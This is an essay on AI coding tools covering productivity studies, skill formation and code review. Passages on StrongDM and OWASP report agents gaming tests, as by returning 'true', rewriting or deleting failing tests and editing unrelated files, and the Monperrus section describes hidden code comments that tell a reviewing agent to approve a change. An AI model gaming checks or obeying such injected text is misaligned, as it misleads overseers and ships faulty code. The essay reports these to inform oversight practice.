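Figures from 2026 suggest that junior engineers have caught up with senior ones in the time they save with AI, at least by their own estimates. Engineering Enablement's *AI Impact Report* (2026), which draws on data from more than 400 companies, puts the time saved by junior engineers who use AI every day at 4.9 hours a week in the first quarter. Engineers at staff level and above, the most senior technical grades, saved 4.8 hours. The senior group had saved more than the juniors in the previous quarter.

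A difference of six minutes a week is too small to rank the groups. The data set had also grown by more than 40% since the previous quarter, so a different mix of companies could have produced the change. The figures leave out any time colleagues spent on the juniors' code, and the newsletter advises companies to watch the quality of that code more closely.

### Who reviews the additional code

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied contributors and reviewers together in Microsoft-owned open-source projects. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and recommended it for only some programming languages. The researchers compared projects and contributors that used those languages with those that did not, before and after the release.

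| Group | Change after the preview |
|---|---|
| Least active contributors | 43.5% more commits, 17.7% more pull requests |
| Core developers | 19% fewer commits, 6.5% more reviewing |
| Projects as a whole | 2.4% more rework on pull requests before the merge |

As expected from the two-developer example, people less involved in a project produce more, and the people who know it best spend more time checking.

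The paper's title claims more than the data support, however, because the researchers counted commits and reviews but not hours. The rise in reviewing also looks too small to explain the fall in commits. Suppose a core developer spends ten hours a week writing code and five reviewing it. If fewer commits mean proportionally less writing, a 19% cut frees almost two hours, while 6.5% more reviewing takes about 20 minutes. Unless each review also became much longer, core developers must have spent most of the freed time on something else.

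Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot, only who worked in a language it supported. The preview offered completions from a 2021 model, so we can infer little about agents from the size of the effects. Rework increased only slightly even then.

### How much practice with AI helps

Many developers believe that people who gain little from AI have simply not learned to use it. METR's first trial had too few developers to show whether this is true.

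Demirer and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI coding tools grew mainly because the models improved, not because individual users learned. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, and rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. If practice had mattered most, the gain should have grown steadily. Early users of Copilot's completions in 2022, whose model did not change during the study, showed no growth after the initial burst of activity.

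Commit counts are a crude measure of whether developers improve with practice. A developer who learns to describe her team's conventions in her requests may make the same number of commits but spend less time fixing each one. Initial enthusiasm for a new tool could also hide some learning by raising the early commit counts.

Skill may also affect comparisons between tools. Adopters of Claude Code made 199% more commits in the long run, and adopters of GitHub's supervised agent made 43% more. Demirer and colleagues think that Claude Code, which people mostly operate by typing commands, may have attracted more sophisticated programmers who would have gained more from any tool. They cannot separate the effect of each tool from differences between the people who chose it.

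### Why novices and experts can both gain most

Some of the disagreement comes from arithmetic. Demirer and colleagues divided adopters of supervised agents into four groups by how many commits they made each week before adoption. The last column below is the product of the other two, so it is approximate.

| Commits per week before | Increase with supervised agents | Additional commits per week |
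|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The least active developers gained the most in percentage terms, while the most active added the most commits. Percentages are more useful for judging how AI changes an individual's work, and commits for judging its effect on the total amount of software. Activity on public projects is an imperfect measure of skill, because an expert who works mainly on private code appears inactive.

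Studies also disagree because they examined different tools and measured different things. The evidence that beginners gain most comes mainly from studies of code completion, which supplies syntax and common patterns that a beginner would otherwise have to look up. Much of the evidence in favour of experienced developers concerns agents, or uses measures such as acceptance that depend on judging finished code. In the two-developer example, the newcomer saves more of his own time than the expert does, but the team keeps only part of the newcomer's saving and all of the expert's.

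Familiarity with the code and general programming ability affect the saving in opposite ways. A task takes longer by hand when the developer doesn't know the code well, which leaves more time for AI to save, while high general ability helps her read the AI's draft and find its mistakes. If so, AI should save the most net time for a good programmer working in code she doesn't know well, such as an experienced developer who has just changed jobs.

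None of these studies tested that combination directly, though AI slowed METR's veterans less on unfamiliar tasks. Such a developer would still miss rules specific to the application, like the shop's decision about stacking discounts, so she would need a reviewer who knows the code.

### What developers learn when AI writes the code

Newcomers become experts by working on the code, and AI may change how much they learn from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which was able to write correct code for both assigned tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

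The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, but it is about 15% of the total marks. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them more about debugging. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years.

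AI did not save a significant amount of time either, although four of the 26 people without it failed to finish the second task. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster. Recordings showed that several people without AI lost time on basic Python, such as formatting text. The researchers added hints on those points for the main study, and AI's time advantage was no longer significant. The samples were small, but the difference between the two studies suggests that AI saved time mainly by supplying general knowledge that some participants lacked.

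How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the participants with AI into six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
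| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. If this held more widely, a team could preserve most of the learning while losing little time. But the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have already been better learners.

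The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so it does not show whether people who use AI every day eventually catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat window does, because a developer has to think about the problem to write a question in chat. They did not test agents, but in a trial by Balepur and colleagues, students who built a game with an agent understood their own code less well than students who used a limited chatbot.

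*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who belonged to teams in elite contests. One explanation is that elite contests forbid AI, so they select for people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. The study is observational, so the slower improvement may also reflect struggling learners turning to AI.

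### Fewer people who can judge the code

In the formula, learning lowers a developer's future H, R and F. Suppose that half of all drafts are usable and that the newcomer uses AI for his first 40 tasks, saving 50 minutes on each, or 2,000 in all. Suppose also that doing those tasks by hand would have made him an expert, and that he learns nothing with AI. Each later task then takes him 70 minutes instead of the 45 he would have needed as an expert working by hand. After 80 more tasks, he has lost the 2,000 minutes he saved.

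Real developers learn something while using AI, so the loss should take longer to appear. It would also shrink if better models produced more usable drafts, because experts' advantage comes partly from repairing bad ones.

The team may lose more, since the newcomer also can't take over reviews, which fall mostly to people who know the code. If newcomers merge many changes without learning how the application fits together, the company has more code to review but no more reviewers. Debugging, where Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap, is also a large part of reviewing.

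Company records are unlikely to reveal such a loss early. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use are far better at showing how people apply existing skills than how they acquire new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper therefore treats the erosion of skills across the workforce as an open question.

Companies may also be employing fewer juniors who could become experts. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The figure covers many occupations besides programming,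 but if the same is happening in software teams, the experts who review code today will have fewer successors, however well the remaining juniors use AI.

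## Who or what should review the code

If agents write more code while fewer people learn to judge it, a team has to decide which changes the reviewers who can judge code should still read. Teams can move some of the reviewing to authors and AI tools, and a few companies no longer require a human reviewer.

### What reviewers look for now

Newman, Bird and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026 (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). Among 322 respondents who compared their reviews with those before AI, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level concerns, such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

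AI tools make this shift possible by removing many small faults before a person opens the pull request. AI also makes it necessary, because reviewers have too much code to read closely. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% of respondents said more often than before and 19% said less often.

| Problem for the reviewer | Occurs at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
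|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Extra time spent on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Code broke architectural or style conventions | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Code repeated an existing function | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

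Reviewers reported no more broken conventions than before, and the apparent rise in repeated functions could be due to chance. But people who read less thoroughly notice fewer of these faults.

All the interviewees had trouble keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. Another complaint was that some authors did not take responsibility for their code. Some had not read what they submitted, and when a reviewer asked about a line, they answered that the AI had written it that way. Others passed the reviewer's comments to their agent and sent back whatever it produced, so the reviewer was in effect prompting the agent through the author. In the time formula, the author skips the reading time R, and the reviewer does the reading instead, without knowing what the author asked the AI to do.

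Survey respondents described a milder problem than the interviewees did. Only 24% said that code authors failed to address their comments more often than before, and 31% said it happened less often. Newman and colleagues had picked most interviewees because they reviewed so much code, so the problem may be worst for the busiest reviewers. Only about 9% of the people who received the survey answered it, and they had to rely on memory to compare their work with an earlier period.

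### Moving work back to the author

Respondents marked which strategies for dealing with review overload they had used or seen, then chose the two most helpful. The last two columns are an interpretation of who does more work and who does less under each strategy.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | More work for | Less work for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% | Author, tool | Reviewer |
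| Authors explain the intent and the decisions behind a change | 36% | 26% | Author | Reviewer |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge | 40% | 19% | Experienced developers | Authors, reviewers |
| Management rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% | Reviewers | Authors who are waiting |
| Reviewers get only changes that are ready to merge | 41% | 15% | Author, automated checks | Reviewer |
| The system blocks very large changes | 18% | 11% | Author | Reviewer |
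| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | The added reviewers | Existing reviewers |

People could choose only strategies they had used, so the ranking favours common ones. Dividing the second column by the first roughly corrects for this. About 70% of those who had seen authors explain their intent chose that strategy, compared with about two thirds for self-review and about a third for extra reviewers. With or without the correction, the top strategies require more work from the author. In a separate part of the survey, on AI review, the top choice was again a check before the human review. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before they submit anything.

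Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer at the shop spends 8 minutes on each draft running an AI reviewer and reading its comments. In half of the drafts, the AI finds a fault that the human reviewer would otherwise have found. The human reviewer would have spent 15 minutes explaining that fault and reading the corrected version, and the developer would have spent 10 minutes getting back into the change. The AI review therefore takes 8 minutes per draft and saves an average of 12.5. The human reviewer gains 7.5 minutes per draft, while the developer has a net loss of 3.

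If the tool finds such a fault in only a fifth of the drafts, the team loses 3 minutes per change, although the reviewer still saves 3 minutes. A team with a long review queue might accept that loss, because reviewers' time limits how much the team can merge.

Who runs the tool also matters, because someone has to check its comments. One interviewee avoided running AI on colleagues' pull requests because they would then be responsible for verifying everything it produced. When the code's author runs the tool, the author checks the comments and usually knows the purpose of the change better than a colleague does.

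Explaining the intent may take little extra effort, because the agent has already produced much of the explanation. Osmani points out that agents weigh alternatives as they work, but developers usually discard this reasoning along with the session. An agent could instead attach a short log of what it tried and rejected. The log would explain why the code looks as it does, but the author would still have to explain why the shop needs the change.

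Documenting unwritten knowledge takes longer at first, but the same instructions can then guide both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it. Rewarding people for reviewing shortens the review queue but doesn't make each review quicker.

These are opinions about helpfulness, and nobody measured whether the strategies saved time.

### What AI reviewers add

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and leaves comments, as a colleague would. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code. Of those who judged its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet respondents who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who did not.

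Newman and colleagues think that a heavy load leads people to adopt AI review, which would explain the pattern. If so, AI users might have been further behind without the tool. Still, the result shows that widespread AI review has not removed the overload, which fits the long review delays that Chen and Stratton found. This may be partly because the tools create extra work. More than half of respondents said that, at least half the time, AI comments missed important issues or were too long or complicated.

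AI reviewers also differ greatly in what they find. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. Together they flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four.

The tools probably overlap so little because they look for different things and raise many minor points. If they had all been looking for the same faults, with equal skill and independently of one another, so little overlap would mean that each found only about 4% of them. Running several tools catches more, but it gives people more to check. The four tools made 679 comments, or almost five per pull request. At two minutes each, checking them would take about nine minutes per pull request.

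Osmani also cites Anthropic's figures for its own AI reviewer. The share of the company's pull requests that received a substantive review rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. Engineers may ignore bad comments without marking them, so the true error rate could be higher. But many of those pull requests would otherwise have had little more than a glance, so even a fallible AI reviewer is a clear improvement.

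### Two teams that stopped requiring human review

The security software company StrongDM set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, describes the team's rules, which forbid people to write or review code. People describe what the software should do, and agents write it and run checks until the result is good enough. The software developer Willison (2026) saw a demonstration and likened the method to a "dark factory", a plant where robots work with the lights off.

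McCarthy advises teams that work this way to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI computing for each engineer. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial, a team that follows this advice would have to save nearly seven hours per engineer each day to cover the cost.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that a team started from an empty codebase in August 2025, and reports that Codex wrote every line. After five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged about 1,500 pull requests. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until all the agent reviewers approve. People may review a pull request but do not have to.

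Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built it by hand for comparison, and a team writing by hand would probably not have written a million lines. Early progress was slower than the team expected because the engineers first had to build the tools and structure that Codex needed. Neither company's account gives a fault rate or the hours people spent.

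### Whether agents can check one another

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case for replacing human reviewers. Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents can find faults, enforce style, explain changes and keep a team informed more cheaply than people can. An agent can also run the tests and read a function's whole history, while a person usually sees only the changed lines. Human reviewers also tend to approve long code written by an agent because it looks right and passes the tests.

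Survey evidence partly supports that last claim. Kerner reports that in LeadDev's November survey, sponsored by the AI-review company CodeRabbit, 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. An AI reviewer should therefore be compared with a hurried person, not a careful one.

But Monperrus relies heavily on benchmarks that grade fixes by running tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. Monperrus answers the objection about architecture by citing studies from 2013 and 2015, in which reviewers mostly commented on small matters, and sees design documents as a better place to protect the architecture. However, most reviewers in the 2026 survey say they now concentrate on design, so the older studies may no longer describe what people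 contribute.

A reviewing agent may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose the writing agent misses 20% of the faults in its own code, and the reviewing agent misses 20% of all faults. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If the two agents share a model and miss exactly the same faults, the figure stays at 20%, and the second check only makes people more confident in the code. Real pairs of agents fall somewhere in between. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

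Monperrus suggests using several different models, requiring them to agree and training them to express uncertainty. This helps catch faults that at least one model can detect, but not code that breaks the shop's ban on combining discount codes, because none of the models has information about that rule.

Reviewing agents are also open to an attack that does not work on people. Someone submitting a change can hide text in a code comment that tells the agent to approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. The risk is greatest for open-source projects, where strangers submit code.

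Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone is legally accountable. The disagreement is therefore about how many changes need human approval.

### Whether unread code needs conventions

If no person will read the code, making it readable for people seems pointless. Lopopolo accepts that Codex's code does not always match human taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and clear to later agents. Accepting this in matters such as layout saves effort at little risk.

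The same team is strict about structure, however. Each part of the product has a fixed series of layers, and automatic checkers block code that uses them in the wrong order. Other checkers enforce naming rules and limit file size. The team also prefers shared components to new helpers written by an agent. In the shop, the layer rules would have stopped the direct database query that skipped the audit layer.

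The team needs these rules because Codex copies the patterns it finds in the codebase, including bad ones. Lopopolo writes that a software company usually postpones this kind of architecture until it has hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early. Agents may therefore let a team drop conventions that only help human readers, but most of what makes code fit an application remains useful.

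A person may still have to understand code that nobody has ever read, for example if an online shop's checkout fails and the agent can't find the cause.

### Whether fixing later can replace fixing now

When an agent can rewrite part of an application in minutes, a team might merge imperfect code and replace it if it causes trouble. Lopopolo defends a version of this approach, arguing that agents propose changes far faster than people can attend to them, so corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work. Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that makes fewer changes.

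At first, the OpenAI team's engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working time, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their principles into the codebase and set agents to search regularly for violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The team therefore refactors continuously, with less human effort, rather than rewriting code instead of refactoring it.

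A rewrite also fixes only the code. An agent could replace the shop's discount feature in ten minutes, but that would not restore the missing audit log entries or recover the money lost on combined discounts. Whoever requests the rewrite has to know which oddities in the old code are deliberate, like the line that a developer in METR's first trial knew had to stay. If that knowledge exists only in the old code, the new version will probably lose it.

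### Whether testing outcomes is enough

StrongDM's agents soon found ways around ordinary tests. McCarthy gives the example of code that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test without doing the job. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore describes complete user tasks, called scenarios, and often stores them outside the codebase so that the coding agents can't adapt to them.

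A language model then judges the results by the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Most companies would once have thought such imitations too expensive to build.

This method is much stronger than letting an agent write its own tests. If 3,000 independent runs of realistic purchases all succeed, the shop can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar purchases would fail. But the shop learns nothing about purchases unlike those in its scenarios. A model that judges user satisfaction might also count a mistake as a success, because a customer who was wrongly allowed to combine two discount codes would be very satisfied.

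Osmani argues that AI review has the same gap, because a model examines existing code and seldom points out a requirement that nobody wrote down. Test results are also a poor guide to later maintenance. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, whether a fix passed its tests was almost unrelated to whether it followed the project's design.

Scenarios work best when people can state in advance what counts as success. StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying intent and correcting the system as a whole. Some of the time saved on reading code therefore goes into writing scenarios, but McCarthy doesn't say how much.

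### Why some rules still name a person

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes nearly the opposite position. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells teams to give every AI-written change a human owner and to require a developer's approval before merging it. An AI reviewer's approval does not count as a substitute.

Security is one reason to have people review AI-written code. Agents sometimes make failing tests pass by deleting or weakening them, and they often edit files unrelated to the request. A reviewer who has just read the change description tends to look only for what it mentions. OWASP therefore advises people to review every file, examine changed tests closely and write the tests for security-critical code by hand. This makes review slower, but the guidance doesn't estimate by how much.

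The other reason is accountability. LeadDev asked survey respondents who is responsible when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it. About 48% named the person who requested the change, and only 14% the person who approved it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules invert how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not prepared for this. Naming an owner makes clear whom to ask after a failure, but does not ensure that the owner understood the code.

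Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, voted on its rules for AI-written contributions in August 2026. Its *General Resolution* (2026) expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-written material before they submit it, and holds them responsible for it. It encourages them to disclose their use of AI but does not require it. Newman and colleagues describe Debian as requiring human review of every pull request, but the resolution covers only the contributor's own review of AI-written material and does not add a second reader. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, the people who check packages still have only the changed lines to go by.

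Supporters of the defeated ban worried about losing shared understanding. They argued that newcomers who submit AI-written packages add to reviewers' work but do not learn enough to replace reviewers who burn out. Respondents at the company that Newman and colleagues studied see a similar loss, and 62% said that reviewing now feels less like mentoring. One interviewee did not want to fully automate reviews because reading them was the main way to keep track of the product.

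Monperrus replies that an agent can write better explanations than a busy colleague, though a team would need pair programming and mentoring to replace review conversations. But an explanation spreads knowledge only if somebody reads it, and a required review gives at least one person a reason to read it.

A team could instead check whether people understand the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of finished work and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI help. If those people cannot explain a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). The proposal is for companies that develop the most advanced AI, and nobody has tried it yet. An ordinary team could also audit random samples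 of its work, but each audit takes up to 90 minutes of several people's time, plus preparation.

### How often people review AI-written changes

In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. Records from public projects are roughly consistent with this, although the share of code reviewed depends on what counts as a review.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Developers seem to have trusted agents' work at first and then treated it more like work written by people.

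In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. People check agents' changes more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from such data whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

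Bodkin and colleagues examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, so a few very active people probably account for it. Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, usually with automation, had a review rate below 30%.

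Human reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Many of the other changes may be AI-written too, because the researchers could detect only visible traces of AI. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor with signs of AI use submitted 202% more code. If that increase and the 36% figure applied to the same code, the total number of comments would be about 9% higher than before (3.02 × 0.36 ≈ 1.09). Reviewers may therefore be giving about as much attention in total as before, spread over three times as much code.

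### Throwaway programs and long-lived systems

Osmani suggests that a team base the amount of review on how much damage a fault would do, how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. A developer building a prototype alone can rely mostly on tests and an AI reviewer, because nobody else needs to learn the code and a fault harms no one. Osmani warns against also skipping the tests, since that only postpones the work.

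The first two factors can be combined in one comparison. Let r be the minutes a person needs to review the code, p the chance that they catch a fault nothing else would catch, and D the minutes needed to deal with that fault later. The review saves time on average if r is less than p × D.

| Change (invented numbers) | r | p | D | p × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that renames product photos once | 10 | 5% | 20 | 1 |
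| Internal sales dashboard | 20 | 5% | 240 | 12 |
| Checkout | 30 | 5% | 2,400 | 120 |

Only the checkout review saves time here. As AI reviewers improve, p falls and human review is worthwhile for fewer changes. The comparison leaves out harm to customers and what the reviewer learns, and both are reasons to review code that will last.

CodeRabbit works this way. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without a human review. The company tracks the faults each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without review, a person reviews that engineer's work until their record improves. CodeRabbit profits when other companies rely on AI review, but it also bears the consequences of its own policy.

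It is hard to tell which changes are risky before anyone has read them. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer attention. The shop's discount code looked like a small feature, yet it affected payments and the audit log. A rule based on which files a change touches is more reliable than a judgement about each change. OWASP recommends naming required reviewers for sensitive files. In the shop, any change to the checkout folder would then go to someone who knows that code.

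The risk can also grow without any change to the code. Osmani describes projects that gain users while the developers keep working as they did alone, often until something fails. The sales dashboard might later supply the figures for the company's tax return, and a missed fault would then take far more than 240 minutes to fix.

OpenAI's product suited a trial of optional review because it began as an internal test version, with no existing code it had to fit. StrongDM's software guards other companies' systems, so a missed fault could do much more damage. Both experiments were less than a year old when the companies described them, and Lopopolo writes that the OpenAI team does not yet know how the architecture of a codebase written entirely by agents will hold up over years.
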